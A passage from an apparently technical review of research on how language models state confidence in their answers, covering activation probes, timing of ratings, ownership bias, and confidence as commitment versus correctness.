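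This account is probably incomplete, and Kumaran and colleagues call storage the dominant route, not the only one. Cutting the colon off from the line break left almost four fifths of the ratings unchanged. With the longer prompt that listed the phrases, the same cut had no effect, perhaps because the information also travels through the hundred or more tokens in between.

The stored information goes beyond the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Another analysis in the paper gives about 75% for this position, so the exact share is uncertain. The extra information helps predict how Gemma will rate its answer, but not necessarily whether the answer is correct. The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings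 did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71.

In these models, the activations at any position depend only on the text up to that point. If that text is identical, whatever confidence a model stores after the second sentence of a biography is the same whether the rating follows immediately or three paragraphs later. A later rating in the same conversation can still draw on that stored confidence, but it can also draw on everything the model has written since, including a sentence that contradicts the claim. The two ratings can therefore differ even if both draw on the same stored confidence.

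A sentence that makes one claim resembles a short answer, so the model probably stores a confidence value at the end of it in a similar way. It is conjecture that the model stores three separate values for a sentence with three claims, or that it makes much use of values stored far back when it gives a rating. In Magistral, which reasons at length before it answers, ablation at the line break had no clear effect, because the reasoning text carried the same information. Researchers could test for per-sentence storage in a biography by steering the activations at the end of one sentence and checking whether only that sentence's rating changes.

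Many post-hoc ratings can't use a stored value because a splitter rewrites the claim and a fresh call presents it alone, so the model has to evaluate a new sentence. The gap Jiang and colleagues found between early and late ratings doesn't help here either, because both came after the answer.

### Confidence before and after answering

If confidence forms after the answer, a rating given beforehand should be worse. Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared the two in seven models. Each model first estimated its chance of solving a problem without attempting it, then answered, and then estimated the chance that its answer was correct. The results for factual questions are the closest to claims in a biography:

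| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-7B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The AUROC rose by 4 to 8 points in all seven models, although most of these increases are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. On mathematics, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79, presumably because working through a problem shows how hard it is, but on logic puzzles it fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

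The two prompts differed in content as well as timing. The prompt before the answer told the model to think about the number of steps and the ways it might fail, while the prompt after the answer asked only for a probability. Kale also selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. This selection alone would make a model that normally gets 90% right look overconfident, so the ECE figures don't describe ordinary use.

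Some of the relevant information exists before the answer. Kale trained probes, simple classifiers that predict correctness from activations, on factual questions. Averaged over the five open models, they reached an AUROC of 0.70 before the answer and 0.76 after it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, activations just before the answer to a multiple-choice question explained 39% of the variation in Gemma's later ratings. However, Kumaran and colleagues found that steering the activations just before an answer to an open question left the rating unchanged, so a position can hold information that the model doesn't use for its rating.

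An inline tag follows its sentence, so it counts as a rating after the answer. These results are therefore a reasonable argument for putting the score after the claim rather than before it. The prompt in *Think Through Uncertainty* has the model write out each claim before scoring it, so its scores also count as "after" ratings, even though they precede the finished text. Asking a model how accurate its biography will be before it has chosen any facts is closer to Kale's "before" condition, but how much worse that forecast would be is conjecture.

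### The same answer from the model or from the user

A confidence rating also depends on who seems to have given the answer. Chat models receive a conversation in which markers separate the user's messages from the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* presented identical answers either as the model's earlier reply or inside the user's message, and asked for the model's confidence in three ways. The table shows how many percentage points higher the average confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own. The first four rows average six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

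| Test | P(True) | Percentage | Seven labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, open answers | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 on MMLU, multiple choice | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The gap differed greatly between models, which the averages do not show. When models stated their confidence as percentages on multiple-choice MMLU, the gap was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3-30B.

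The effect, which the paper calls an ownership bias, comes from how the prompt presents the answer, not from the model recognizing its own work. On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers attributed each of the four options to the model in turn, so most of the "own" answers were ones it would not have given. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, since one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

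Kim and Kang found a much smaller effect when they varied the actual source of a wrong answer. Models' stated confidence was 4.4 points higher for their own wrong answers than for another model's wrong answers to the same questions. Even this difference may reflect how plausible the model rates the answer more than who wrote it, because a model usually gives the answer it rates most plausible.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* recommends putting the answer in the user's message, which lowered the ECE on multiple-choice MMLU by 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for labels. These gains nearly equal the drops in average confidence, and a uniform cut in every rating would lower the ECE as much without improving the ranking. Lower confidence reduced the ECE because only one option in four was correct, while the confidences for a question's four options added up to far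 more than 100% on average.

Claims in a long answer are more often true, so the same cut could make calibration worse. Suppose 80% of a model's claims are true and its average rating is 0.85. Lowering every rating by 18 points would turn 5 points of overconfidence into 13 points of underconfidence.

The rest of the conversation can shift ratings too. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models rated the same partial solutions lower on average when the prompt contained no additional context. In *Not One Belief* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence changed mainly with the number of dialogue turns, not with the evidence. P(True) barely changed when the user asked again or agreed, and changed mostly when the user contradicted the model and offered a wrong alternative.

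A model will probably give claims higher ratings in the conversation where it wrote them than in a fresh conversation where they appear in the user's message. With inline tags, the model always rates text in its own turn, with its earlier scores also in context. Comparing inline tags with ratings from a fresh conversation therefore changes both the apparent author and the timing. The size of the effect of apparent authorship on ratings of claims in a biography is conjecture, especially for claims that a splitter has reworded. Researchers could measure it by having the model rate the same list of claims in both places with the same prompt.

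### Standing by an answer and being right

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* examined how models use their confidence. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and later received the same questions with an added option to abstain. Gemma 3 27B abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Steering it towards low confidence raised this rate to as much as 66.5%, and steering it towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

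The models had also stated their confidence in a separate call, before they had the option to abstain. In all four models, this rating helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, although it separated right from wrong answers less well than those probabilities did. The researchers take this as a sign that models can detect errors using information that token probabilities lack.

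In a follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer a question, state their confidence in the answer, and decide in a further call whether to show it to a user or withhold it. Kumaran used AUROC to compare how well each kind of confidence predicted this decision with how well it predicted correctness. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the AUROC for the decision was higher by a median of 0.13 with verbal labels and 0.20 with ratings from 0 to 100. With token probabilities, the difference was only 0.02. In the four reasoning models, which gave only labels, the median difference was 0.16.

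Such a gap doesn't prove that ratings express commitment. A model that tries to estimate correctness and withholds everything it rates below 0.6 would also show the gap, because its ratings would predict its decisions perfectly but correctness only imperfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could explain. In the models without reasoning, the remainder of the label ratings still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but didn't help find errors (median AUROC 0.49 for correctness).

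Ratings and decisions may agree partly because their prompts are similar. Both prompts include the question and the model's previous answer, while the token probabilities come from the call that produced the answer.

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B, using activations from right after the answer, before any request to decide. The probes predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since the decision depends only on the model, while correctness depends on facts the model may not have. But the two probes also relied on almost perpendicular directions in the activations, so information about whether Gemma would stand by its answer was largely separate from information about whether the answer was right.

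The study also allows a direct comparison of labels and numbers, because the models without reasoning rated the same answers both ways. The labels were the ten phrases with their probability ranges, and the study treated each label as the midpoint of its range.

| Model and dataset | AUROC, labels | AUROC, 0–100 | AUROC, token probabilities | ECE, labels | ECE, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
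| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-235B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

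Labels had lower ECE than numbers in six of the eight rows, partly because of how the labels were converted to probabilities. "Almost certain" counts as 0.95, so a model that always picks the top of the scale looks 5 points less overconfident with labels than with numbers. Neither format ranked answers well or was consistently better at it than the other. Gemma 4 gave a usable number for only 296 of 500 MMLU-Pro answers, and all but four of those numbers were 100.

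When a model rated the same answer with both a label and a number, the two ratings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.36 to 0.51 on SimpleQA and 0.03 to 0.46 on MMLU-Pro. Clustered ratings explain some of the weak correlation, but switching between the two scales would still noticeably change which answers a reader checks first.

Readers can reasonably take a high rating in a long answer partly as a sign that the model would keep the claim if asked. A more speculative conjecture is that including a claim may already commit the model to it, so ratings based on commitment would be high for nearly every claim. This would help explain ties within an answer. Researchers could ask a model which claims it would delete from a biography it wrote, and check whether its ratings predict the deletions better than they predict the errors.

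### Informative activations behind uninformative ratings

In small models, the stated rating can be almost useless even when the activations contain much information. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) put 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B and asked for a confidence percentage with each answer. The model gave a rating at the top of the scale 97.7% of the time, although only 57% of its answers were correct.

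| Signal from Gemma 3 4B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.55 |
| Spread of the first token's probabilities | 0.70 |
| Probes on activations, depending on layer and position | 0.62 to 0.84 |

The best probe used a middle layer at the last token of the answer, next to the position where Kumaran and colleagues found stored confidence in the larger Gemma.

Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for self-consistency over ten samples. This self-consistency score counts how many samples match the reference answer, so it is calculated from the same correctness it is supposed to predict. The result isn't comparable with those of other studies, which measure self-consistency without reference answers.

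Kale found a similar gap in five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On factual questions, the best probe applied after the answer had an AUROC 0.10 higher than the stated rating and an ECE 0.17 lower. But training on labelled answers gives a probe an advantage over a prompted model, particularly on ECE. A probe could also learn which kinds of question are hard without using the model's own assessment. The first-token result in the table above is cleaner evidence because it requires no labels and still beats the stated rating by 15 points.

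Cacioli then fine-tuned the small Gemma on confidence targets based on how often it got each question right. The planned version failed, but in a later exploratory run the AUROC of the model's stated ratings rose to 0.77. The ratings were almost all 5% or 95%, and the share of correct answers fell by 7.5 percentage points. Training on shuffled targets left the AUROC at 0.50, so practice with the format alone doesn't explain the gain.

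Gemma 4 31B's numeric ratings were also close to chance, so size alone doesn't close the gap. Reasoning models do comparatively better. In Kumaran's study, their labels separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of the seven cases where both were available, although token probabilities are harder to interpret after long reasoning. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 ranked their trivia answers well with prompting alone.

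Many of the experiments on biographies used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Weak ratings from such models probably don't prove that they lack information about which claims are false. A better prompt might bring that information out, but this is conjecture, because the evidence that the models have it comes from token probabilities, probes and training. None of these studies probed the separate claims of a long answer, which would require first finding where the model finishes each claim.
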